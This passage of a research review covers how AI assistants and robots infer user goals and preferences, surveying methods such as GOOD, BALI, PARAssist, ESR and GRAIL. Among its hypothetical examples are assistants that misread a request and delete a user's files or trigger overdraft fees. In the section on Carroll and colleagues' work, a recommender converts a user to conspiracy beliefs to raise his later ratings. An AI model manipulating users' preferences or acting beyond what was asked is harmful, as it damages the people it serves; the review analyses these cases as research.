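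The helper then looks for a subgoal that would be useful under many of the remaining proposals. It multiplies the probability that the user needs the subgoal by the number of steps the helper would save, then subtracts one penalty for its own effort and another for disturbing the home. If the user very likely needs two plates but it is unclear which table they are for, the helper can hand the plates to the user instead of guessing. If it has picked up a fork that turns out to be unnecessary, it puts the fork back. Without the penalty for disturbance, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

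Ten people then controlled the user's character in ten of the test tasks, either alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA saved them more time than either a helper that acted only on the network's most likely goal or one that picked a goal at random. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference in how much NOPA helped these people and a simulated user, although with ten tasks they could have missed a moderate one.

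## Language models that propose goals in words

Even a list of 661 goals, like NOPA's, will leave some out. A cook who asks about lemons may want to descale a kettle or make a hot drink for a sore throat. A large language model doesn't need a list, because it can suggest possible reasons for the question in ordinary words.

The other approaches need a designer to describe the effects of every action, choose the features of a reward function, or pick out the actions that people tend to mention. A language model is trained on a large amount of text in which people ask for things and their reasons become clear. From this text it learns something about what people usually want, which corresponds to the prior in Bayes' rule, and how they ask for it, which corresponds to the likelihood. Nobody has to program it to connect a cough with the hot drink. It can also work with a goal like "something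 quick and Italian", which would be hard to write as a set of end states.

The simplest way to use this knowledge is direct inference, which means giving the model the conversation and asking what the user wants or what to do next. The answer is often a single guess without alternatives, and it can depend heavily on the prompt, as GPT-4o's scores on the gem puzzles showed. In hybrid methods, the language model proposes goals, a separate procedure weighs them, and the assistant uses the weights to choose an action.

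### Open-Universe Assistance Games and GOOD

In the original assistance game, θ never changes and comes from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation, and calls the result an Open-Universe Assistance Game. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. A user's goal might start as "buy cake ingredients" and narrow to "vanilla cake for 12", and the user might add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. A goal leaves the set once the shopping cart satisfies it.

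Exact inference is impossible in practice, because the possible goals include anything a person can put into words. The paper's approximate method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses language models for four steps, with no guarantee that the result is optimal:

1. **Propose.** A model reads the latest exchange and writes new candidates. Each candidate is a short list of goals, and it may include goals that the user has only implied.
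2. **Remove.** A model deletes candidates that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe. A placeholder for "something else" always stays.
3. **Rank.** A model judges which candidates fit the conversation best.
4. **Act.** A model sees the likely and the doubtful candidates and chooses the next action, which can be a question.

There are two versions of the ranking step. In the simpler one, the model just names the most likely candidate. In the probabilistic one, it compares candidates in pairs. The winner of a comparison gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both are equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. With W win points and L loss points, a candidate's score is

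(W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

By default, the assistant acts on a candidate once its score reaches 0.85 and the score's variance is low enough. A candidate that wins its first three comparisons passes with a score of 0.875. A candidate that has lost once needs eight wins to pass.

This score is not the probability that the candidate is correct, because several candidates can score above 0.85 at once, whereas the probabilities of competing goals must add up to 1. The variance also falls as the model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new. The 2025 version, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, was closer to Bayes' rule. It had a language model play users with different goals and used the responses to estimate how likely each goal was.

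### How well GOOD works

The researchers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, simulated household robotics, short Python programming tasks and bug fixes in existing software. Another language model played the user from a written profile, with instructions not to reveal its preferences too quickly. One profile describes a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. The researchers compared GOOD with two assistants that did not track goals, one using the whole conversation and the other a summary of it.

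In every setting, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both these assistants on the finished task, at a slightly higher cost per round. GOOD had seven configurations and each of the others had one, so part of its advantage may come from picking the best of several. A language model also scored the results. The researchers checked such scores against human ratings in a smaller study with an older model.

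| Assistant | Shopping, rated by people | Shopping, rated by a model | Robot, rated by people | Robot, rated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no goal tracking | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, pairwise comparison | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, single most likely candidate | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

People preferred both versions of GOOD to the assistant without goal tracking, but saw almost no difference between the two versions. On the robot tasks, the language model's scores for the two differed by 28 points. The human ratings are therefore good evidence that tracking goals helps, but they don't show that the probabilistic ranking is worth using.

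A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the answers standing in for goals. When the 20 candidates included the correct answer, pairwise comparison always ranked it first, while asking the model for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, every method scored between 27% and 37%. With a language model, the designer doesn't have to list the goals, but no ranking method can find the true goal if the model's list doesn't include it.

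### BALI: stated preferences and observed actions

GOOD infers goals only from the conversation. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine what people say with what they do. In one of their examples, a person says, "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetches oats and fruit, so the goal is probably fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait. Their method, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), is for a person and a robot who take turns. On each turn, the robot does the following:

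1. It summarizes the person's words and actions in one sentence.
2. It has a language model propose goals and score how well each fits the evidence.
3. If it is too uncertain, it asks a question and takes the answer into account.
4. It builds a planning tree, which branches into the possible sequences of robot and human actions over the next few turns. A language model prunes actions that don't fit the likely goals.
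5. It scores the remaining actions, takes the first action on the best branch, and starts again on its next turn.

The score of an action a is

S(a) = Σ w_g · F_g(a) + Σ w_l · F_l(a)

Here F_g(a) is the relevance of the action to goal g, F_l(a) is its relevance to a stated preference l, such as "healthy", and the w's are adjustable weights. A language model supplies the relevance scores. The value of a branch is the sum of the scores of its actions. Cutting fruit is relevant to both oatmeal and parfait, so the robot can start on it before it knows which one the person wants.

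BALI decides whether to ask a question by comparing its uncertainty about the goal with the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then declines. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. After "Are there any lemons?", the kitchen robot gave the three possible goals probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so the entropy was 86% of its maximum. The entropy fell to just under 50% after the cook took out the sugar. If the cost of interrupting were 60% on the same scale, the robot would ask a question before seeing the sugar but not afterwards. It would choose the question it expected to reduce the entropy most, such as "Do you want something warm or chilled?"

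Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated user stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and followed one of 30 recipes, which averaged about 23 steps. The robot did not have the list of recipes.

| Method | Unnecessary steps per session | Share of the session with the true goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (smaller model) | 13.1 | 56.4% |
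| Actions alone | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions (smaller model) | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions (larger model) | 3.1 | 78.9% |

Without questions, BALI identified the goal barely more often than GOOD did, but it wasted far fewer steps. This is probably because BALI looks ahead and favours actions that suit several goals, while GOOD, as Ghose and colleagues set it up, chose its action directly from its top-ranked goal. BALI became much better at identifying the goal when it asked roughly two questions per session.

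A list of goals is still valuable when a designer can write one. Ghose and colleagues gave one version of BALI the 30 recipes and 10,000 example sequences for each. Its unnecessary steps fell to 0.12 per session, and to zero when it could ask questions.

The simulated users made no mistakes and never changed their goals. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm with three members of their research group. One of them asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie. The robot started blending when it should have fetched more ingredients.

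### Learning what help one person wants

A language model's general knowledge doesn't include which tasks a particular person would rather hand over. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a robot learns this by comparing the tasks a person does alone with the tasks they ask the robot to do. An image-processing model rates each task on 15 demands, including reaching overhead, bending down, strength and memory. A simple statistical model then estimates from these ratings how likely the person is to want help with the task. When a request is ambiguous, the image-processing model proposes tasks and rates how relevant each one is to the situation. The robot multiplies each relevance rating by the estimated preference and offers the tasks with the highest scores.

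In the main test, a user opened a washing machine, pressed some buttons and said, "Help me with the laundry." Only the user's history varied. If the user had previously asked for help reaching high places, the robot most often offered to fetch a garment from the top of the dryer. After requests involving bending, it offered to pick up a sock from the floor, and after requests involving heavy lifting, it offered to bring the detergent.

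In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions suited both the history and the laundry. When Aliasghari and Nejat removed the preference score, neither suggestion suited the history in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials. The researchers judged the suggestions themselves and have not yet tested whether users agree. Generating the suggestions took about a minute on average, longer than many people would need to pick up the sock.

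### Unstated goals and invented ones

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) measured how well language models name goal conditions that a user has left unsaid. It used 500 problems from five standard planning domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Childsnack (serving sandwiches), Driverlog (delivering packages), Rovers (exploring a planet) and Satellite (taking images from orbit). The user had four or five goal conditions on average, of which the robot knew about two. The language model received formal descriptions of the problem and the plan the user expected the robot to follow, and had to name every condition the user wanted.

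The plan reveals a lot about the goal, because carrying it out would satisfy all the hidden conditions. But it would also have side effects. A plan for lemonade ends with a full jug on the table, peel in the bin and an empty fruit bowl, and the model has to infer that the user wanted only the jug.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested each model with and without a round of questions, which another language model answered in the role of the user. The table gives averages over the five domains for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B. It covers only Blocksworld for Mistral-Small-24B, because many of that model's other runs did not finish. A fourth model, Llama-3.3-70B, finished too few problems for a useful comparison.

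| Model | Questions | Hidden conditions found | Answers completely correct | Answers with an invented condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | No | 39% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma | Yes | 54% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen | No | 58% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen | Yes | 55% | 24% | 36% |
| Mistral | No | 33% | 3% | 82% |
| Mistral | Yes | 46% | 7% | 88% |

Results varied greatly between domains. Without asking questions, Qwen found 75% of the hidden conditions in Rovers and got 52% of the problems completely right. Gemma found 30% in Satellite and got 4% of the problems completely right. Asking questions helped Gemma find more hidden conditions, but both Gemma and Qwen also invented conditions more often. The simulated user may partly explain these results, since it sometimes listed the hidden conditions outright and sometimes mixed false statements into its answers.

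A missed goal can be easier to correct than an invented one. If the robot doesn't know that the cook wants ice in the lemonade, the cook can notice and ask for it. If the robot wrongly infers that the cook wants the fruit bowl emptied, it may throw away good fruit, and the cook may not notice until the next day. A robot can limit the damage by penalizing disturbance, as NOPA does, or by checking before it acts on a goal that nobody mentioned. But missing a condition on how the robot may reach a goal can be just as harmful as inventing a goal. In Sikes and Sreedharan's example, a banking chatbot knows that the user wants the rent paid but not that the user expects to pay by credit card at the end of the month. It pays at once from the user's current account and causes overdraft fees.

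The hit rates are weak evidence about the best current assistants, because the models were fairly small, the problems were in a formal planning language, and the averages leave out runs that didn't finish, including about a third of those in Rovers. The study is more useful as a warning that a model can find more of the user's real goals while also inventing more false ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

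Developers of commercial assistants also give their models written guidance on interpreting requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Anthropic's Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training.

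The document distinguishes between the user's immediate request, the purpose behind it, and standards the user might never think to mention, such as keeping a program in the same programming language. Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but it need not fix them. This is a sensible way to handle an inferred goal, because a user can easily ignore a remark but may have to undo an unwanted change. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what users "really" want. They tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to ask more than necessary on simple tasks.

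The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's corresponding document, lists misunderstanding the task as one way an assistant can pursue the wrong goal. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. An empty desktop fits the words of the request, but few users would think to add that they want to keep their files. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models should work to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details. It measured compliance with the whole Model Spec and reported 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 72% for the older GPT-4o. These figures also cover matters such as tone, so they don't show how often the models interpret a request correctly.

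### Can anyone inspect the user model?

The companies' guidance describes good interpretation but gives no probabilities or penalties, so the weighing happens inside the language model. The main objection to direct inference is that this weighing is hidden. In a Boltzmann model, a designer can look up β to see how reliable users are assumed to be. A language model also makes assumptions about users, but nobody can look them up. When it misinterprets a request, it is hard to tell whether it left out the right goal, assigned it a low probability, or mispredicted how people would ask for it.

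Small changes in the wording of instructions can also alter a language model's assumptions. Sikes and Sreedharan gave models the same files and plans with two slightly different sets of instructions. In the Driverlog domain, Gemma's answers were completely correct 31% of the time with one set and 16% with the other.

Defenders of hybrid methods can reply that these methods make the hypotheses and their weights visible. If GOOD's list contains "vanilla cake for 12" with a score of 0.88, a user who wants a lemon cake can correct it before the assistant buys anything. A developer can also see whether the right goal was missing from the list or had a low score, two problems that need different fixes.

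This advantage is real but partial. The weights still come from a language model, and Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that this makes BALI's scoring variable and opaque. In GOOD, the model that chooses the action receives the whole conversation as well as the list, so its choice may depend on something that isn't on the list. GOOD received much higher interpretability scores than its rivals, but the judge had instructions to mark down any system that showed no goals, so the scores mostly confirm that GOOD has a list.

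### What the methods still assume about users

Language models remove the need for a fixed list of goals, but the assistant still relies on assumptions about the user. The broadest assumption is that the user wants what most people would want. A model trained on thousands of lemonade recipes will tend to suggest lemonade, even to a cook who only uses lemons to clean the sink. PARAssist adjusts for the individual, but only through the demands of a task, and it assumes that people's past requests for help show what they want now.

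GOOD needs users who will answer questions and describe their preferences. Its simulated users also announced when they had finished with a topic, which few real shoppers do. BALI assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout, and it treats every possible answer as equally likely when choosing a question.

In both the tests of GOOD and the hidden-intent study, a language model played the user. Its wording may be unusually easy for another language model to interpret, so the results could overstate how well these methods would infer a person's goals.

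## Whether to infer a goal or a reward function, and whether it stays fixed

BALI scores an action partly by the goals it serves and partly by stated preferences such as "healthy". Most other methods infer either a goal, as plan recognition does, or a reward function, as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does. The choice makes no difference in simple cases, but in others it determines what an assistant can learn about trade-offs and what information it keeps for the user's next request.

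### When both inferences give the same answer

Suppose a cook can want only three things, and every step costs 1 unit whatever the goal. A goal recognizer compares three goals. An IRL learner can compare three reward functions, each of which charges 1 unit per step until the cook reaches one of those goals. If the cook is Boltzmann-rational, both methods calculate

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) · Π [exp(β · Q_g(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(sₜ, a′))]

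Here Q_g(s, a) is minus the total cost of taking action a and then following the lowest-cost route to g. If making lemonade takes four steps starting at the fridge and five starting at the cupboard, both methods assign a probability of 0.73 to a cook who wants lemonade starting at the fridge when β is 1. Given the same priors, they produce the same posterior.

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) describes goal recognition as a set of decision problems that share the same actions and outcomes and differ only in their rewards. The program learns each problem separately, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, then checks which goal's learned values best match the observed actions. The reward has no penalty per step, but a discount factor of 0.9 has a similar effect. Reaching the goal in three steps is worth 81 at the start, compared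 with about 73 for four steps.

The equivalence depends on these conditions. Without step costs or discounting, every route to a goal has the same value, so an action gives no evidence unless it makes a goal unreachable. If the costs are unknown, the IRL learner has to estimate them too. If its prior covers all reward functions instead of three, it also has to consider many that it cannot distinguish by observing behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula can also give different numbers, because it uses only the best plan of each kind.

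### Trade-offs, subgoals and shared costs

A goal such as "be in Denver by 4 p.m." doesn't specify how much the user would pay to arrive an hour sooner, while a reward function can. A goal recognizer that uses action costs can represent some of these tradeoffs, since a goal with costs is a restricted kind of reward function. Side constraints are harder to translate. "No overnight flights" excludes all of them if it is part of the goal, but if it is only a penalty in a reward function, a cheap enough overnight flight can still be chosen.

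Inferring a goal works better than inferring a reward function when a plan is only partly complete. Once the cook has squeezed the lemons, an assistant that has recognized the plan can work out what remains to be done. The cook's behavior is also consistent with valuing lemons on the counter, so an IRL learner might put them out on a day when nobody wants lemonade. In a plan, fetching lemons is a subgoal, and it no longer serves a purpose when the cook drops the goal.

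Costs can carry over from one goal to the next. Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, give the example of a navigation tool that observes drivers with different starting points and destinations and learns one cost for each stretch of road. They prove that there may be no set of costs that makes all the observed plans optimal. Suppose a driver goes from A to B through C, and from A to C through B. The first trip is optimal only if the direct road from A to B costs at least as much as the roads from A to C and C to B combined. The second is optimal only if the direct road from A to C costs at least as much as the roads from A to B and B to C combined. These conditions can't both hold if every road has a positive cost. The paper's algorithm therefore makes as many of the plans optimal as it can. An assistant could treat one of the trips as a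 mistake, but the driver may have had a second goal, such as visiting a shop in C.

### A flight to a funeral

A user tells a booking assistant, "Get me the earliest flight tomorrow." The user is going to a funeral but doesn't mention it. On each of eight earlier trips, the user avoided a long layover. None of those trips offered an early flight, so the assistant can't infer from them how the user feels about flying in the morning.

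Suppose that 10% of travellers are early risers and the rest are late risers. On an ordinary trip, an early riser asks for the earliest flight with probability 0.5 and a late riser with probability 0.02. A learner that considers only lasting preferences will infer that a user who asks for the earliest flight is probably an early riser. But suppose also that one trip in ten has a deadline, and that on those trips both kinds of traveller ask for the earliest flight with probability 0.9. These invented numbers give the following results.

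| What the assistant takes into account | Likelihood for an early riser | Likelihood for a late riser | Probability that the user is an early riser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preferences only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Lasting preferences and possible deadlines | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| The funeral, because the user mentions it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The learner in the first row will book a 6 a.m. flight for next month's holiday, but the learner in the second row will not, because it assigns a probability of 0.60 to this trip having a deadline.

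A goal recognizer that keeps nothing between requests avoids this mistake but loses evidence about the user's lasting preferences. If a user who dislikes long layovers avoids them on a given trip with probability 0.9, and an indifferent user does so with probability 0.5, the eight trips favour dislike over indifference by about 110 to 1. Without that evidence, the recognizer may choose a five-hour stopover next month to save a few dollars.

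Both mistakes are avoidable. The reward learner needs a variable for the purpose of the trip, and the goal recognizer needs to remember costs.

### What "fixed" can mean

The funeral changed the user's reward function if that function covers only departure times and layovers. If it also includes being on time for family events, the function stayed the same and only the circumstances changed. A designer can often keep the reward function fixed by moving whatever varies into the description of the situation, but the assistant then has to infer the situation instead.

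An aim might stay fixed for as little as a single task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a mason and a robot laying bricks when rain forces the crew indoors to install drywall. The water and buckets the robot has brought are still useful, but more mortar would be a waste. The 2026 survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* notes that behaviour that was optimal before the reward changed can mislead a learner afterwards.

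The robot in Ghose and colleagues' method keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might be part of pursuing the current goal. When none of these subsets fits any known way of reaching a goal, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier actions that fit the new goal, preferring those that are common to many goals. For example, a cook who chops vegetables for a salad and then reaches for stock may now be making a stew, and the robot can count the chopping as a step toward it. The robot also does the jobs that are useful for many goals itself, which leaves the person with jobs that reveal the goal.

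In cooking tasks with up to 30 recipes, this method found the new goal faster than three alternatives, including a Bayesian filter that allowed for changing goals but didn't work out which past actions still mattered. The method assumes that nobody can repeat an action and that the robot has a complete list of goals, neither of which is true in real kitchens. It can also miss a change of goal while the new actions still fit the old one.

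Preferences may also vary over days or weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave a different answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. For people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, models predicting their answers became less accurate over time.

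Some of these participants seemed to settle on simpler rules, while others seemed to vary at random. An assistant should update its estimate of the preference in the first case and lower β in the second. Choosing between patients is very different from choosing flights, so the percentages may not apply to flights. But the study shows that asking the same person the same question twice isn't enough to reveal a stable reward function.

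In the strictest sense, a user's preferences are fixed if the assistant can't influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the user's preferences can change every round, but the whole sequence is set before play begins. They prove that learning to assist well faces fundamental limits if preferences can instead depend on earlier rounds. Their condition allows a user to want lemonade on Monday and fish on Tuesday, but not to want fish because the assistant kept recommending it.

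### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this kind of influence with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, in which an action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

θ now stands for everything about the user's state of mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The difficulty is that different values of θ can judge the same action differently. Even an assistant that knew every value of θ, and how each would change, would still need a rule for which ones to serve.

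In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

Judging everything by the user's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10. Initial preferences can also become locked in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and will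 try to restore his belief if he starts to doubt them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgment counts.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores the user's earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
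| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping the user's preferences improve further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user now, ignoring all later steps | Weakens the assistant and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | The version of the user that the designer considers right | Somebody has to choose that version |
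| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the user | Often permits only doing nothing |

Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) requires every version of the user to judge the assistant's policy at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this requirement, because the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them want opposite things.

Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon prevents slow manipulation and removes the incentive for some influence, but it also makes the assistant ignore delayed harms. A recommender system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the user's later loss of trust.

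These cases are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. The danger also depends on the job, since a robot that fetches lemons has little opportunity to change its user's values, while a booking assistant used for years has more. If the booking assistant lists early flights first after the funeral, and the user gets used to picking from the top of the list, the later choices will seem to confirm a preference that the assistant helped to create.

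### Replies to Carroll and colleagues

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts the model but rejects ParetoUD as too conservative. It argues that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to remove it. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity-based commitments, and values. On this view, wanting the earliest flight tomorrow is a practical goal that can change without affecting the commitment to family behind it.

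Their proposed assistant tries to improve the user's well-being within limits on how it may change the user. One limit caps the total conflict between the layers over time. Another requires the user to endorse the whole course of events when looking back from the end.

The second limit gives little protection by itself, because Bob the believer would look back and approve of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues identify the same weakness in the final-reward rule. Kanwal and Tran must therefore rely mainly on their other limits, including one against manipulation. They offer the mathematics as a sketch, and somebody still has to decide how to measure each quantity and how much of it to allow. Their division into layers is more immediately useful, because it gives an assistant a reason to update some preferences faster than others.

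*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a society and examines how closely AI systems should track that society's shifting values.

### Helping without inferring a reward

If reward functions are hard to infer and may not stay fixed, an assistant could try to help without one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that it should increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The measure is the mutual information between the user's present action and a future state:

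I(a^H; s⁺ | s)

Suppose a user is equally likely to turn left or right, and each direction leads to a different room. The mutual information between the turn and the outcome is then 1 bit. If a locked door makes both turns end in the same corridor, the mutual information falls to 0. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will unlock the door without asking which room the user wants.

Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) trains neural networks to predict future states with and without knowledge of the user's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which shows how much the action mattered. ESR measures the influence of the actions the user tends to take rather than all the actions they could take, so it favours the kinds of outcome the user already pursues.

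The researchers also prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the user's average reward. The proof assumes that the user is Boltzmann-rational and can reach every state, and that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. People's actual wants are far less evenly spread, since many cooks want lemonade and hardly any want a lemon in the toaster.

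The main test used the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated human trained by imitation. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, which shows that it can help. The test doesn't show that inferring rewards is a mistake, because a competent method should beat random actions, and an assistant that inferred rewards did no better than random in two kitchens and barely better in the third.

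ESR has to observe the user's actions and learn by trial and error, and the researchers haven't tested it with people. Its objective can also conflict with goals that reduce a person's options. Their example is a couple who can travel to fewer places after deciding to have a child. Similarly, a user may want to buy a non-refundable ticket to a funeral even though it rules out other plans. Empowerment is more suitable before a goal is clear, when the robot can clear the counter and leave the choice of dish to the cook.

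### Learning costs slowly and goals quickly

The funeral example suggests separating what lasts from one request to the next (φ), such as a dislike of layovers, from the goal of the present request (g). The user model becomes P(u | g, φ). After each booking, the assistant keeps its updated beliefs about φ as the prior for the next booking but resets its beliefs about g. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a similar split for assistants that offer help unprompted. It separates working out which kinds of preference matter in the present situation from learning what this user prefers within each kind.

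*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. In its framework, the robot learns the user's costs from demonstrations. In each new task, it uses the joystick movements to infer which object the user wants, applying Bayes' rule with the usual exponential penalty for cost. Like CLIPS, it then chooses actions by their expected cost over all possible goals, so it can help before settling on one.

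Ten people used the new system and a standard one to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. The standard system predicted one object and gave more help as the arm got closer to it. Both systems inferred the goal in the same way. People were significantly faster with the new system and moved the joysticks less. They still tended to prefer the standard one, rating how much they would like to use it at 4.9 out of 7 on average, against 4.1 for the new system, though this difference was not statistically significant.

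The experiment tested only half of the division of labour, because the researchers set the costs by hand, based on the distance to the object. Some people who preferred the standard system had steered against the new one, which suggests that the hand-set costs didn't match how they wanted to move. Javdani and colleagues conclude that assistants may need to learn costs for each person.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) tests whether it helps to learn how someone behaves before inferring their goal. In its example, a person may be walking to a grocery store in the northeast or an office in the southeast. Two equally long routes lead to the store, one going east first and the other north first, but the person always takes the north one, through a park. If the person sets off east, a recognizer that uses only distance can't tell whether they are going to the store or the office,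 while one that has learned the habit infers the office.

GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal by imitating past behaviour. Given the start of a new journey, it finds the policy whose predictions are closest to the observed actions. In a small grid, the researchers compared three versions of GRAIL with Amado and colleagues' GRAQL method. They used F₁ scores, which combine the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases the method finds, with 1 being perfect.

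| Behaviour | Goals | Share of journey seen | GRAQL | GRAIL versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes with a consistent habit | 2 | 20–40% | about 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Unnecessary turns before every move | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Unnecessary turns before every move | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Shortest routes, no added habit | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Shortest routes, no added habit | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79–0.92 |

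Knowing the habit helped most where distance alone couldn't separate the goals. When the agent simply took the shortest route, GRAQL did best with two or four possible goals, but two of the three GRAIL versions beat it with six. GRAIL needed only seven demonstrations per goal in the grid, and its simplest version trained in about 5 seconds per goal, compared with 300 for GRAQL.

The researchers programmed the habits themselves, and GRAIL can recognize only goals for which it has demonstrations. It also learns a separate policy for each goal instead of costs that all goals share. If the walker sets out for a new café, GRAIL has no demonstrations to use, but a learned preference for parks would still help predict the route. Shared costs should therefore suit a user whose goals keep changing, while separate policies should suit a user with a few regular goals and habits that no simple cost explains.

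### Evidence that would favour each choice

Records of one person's requests could settle part of the question. A designer could estimate the person's costs from the first few months and use them to predict choices on later requests with different goals. If the learned costs predict no better than default ones, the assistant can infer a goal for each request and keep nothing from earlier ones. If knowing the purpose of a request adds nothing once the costs are known, a single lasting reward function is enough. The funeral example suggests that both kinds of information will help, but measuring how much requires data from real users.

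A user who rejects a flight that arrives on time probably cares about something the goal leaves out, such as the price or the layover. If the assistant's predictions get worse as its data gets older, it should give old choices less weight. A sudden run of errors that stops when the trip ends suggests that the user's goal was temporary.

Detecting the assistant's influence takes an experiment, because ordinary records don't show what the user would have chosen without it. The designer could randomly vary the order of recommended flights between users for several months, then show everyone the same neutral list. If people who had seen early flights at the top still chose more of them, the assistant would have changed either their preferences or their habits, and a model with a fixed θ would be wrong for that task.

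## How well users plan and what they believe

A user with a fixed goal can still pursue it badly, through poor planning or a false belief. A cook who wants lemonade may plan poorly and squeeze six lemons before noticing that there is no sugar. Another may plan well but send the robot out for lemons because he doesn't know there is a bottle of lemon juice behind the milk. A robot that assumes users plan well and know all the relevant facts can infer the wrong goal in both cases.

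### Random errors and short-sighted plans

Under Boltzmann rationality, a user knows how good every action is but occasionally picks a worse one, and each mistake is independent of the last. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead attribute mistakes to planning. Their simulated users look a limited distance ahead, act on the plan they find, and then plan again, so a single oversight can send them the wrong way for many steps.

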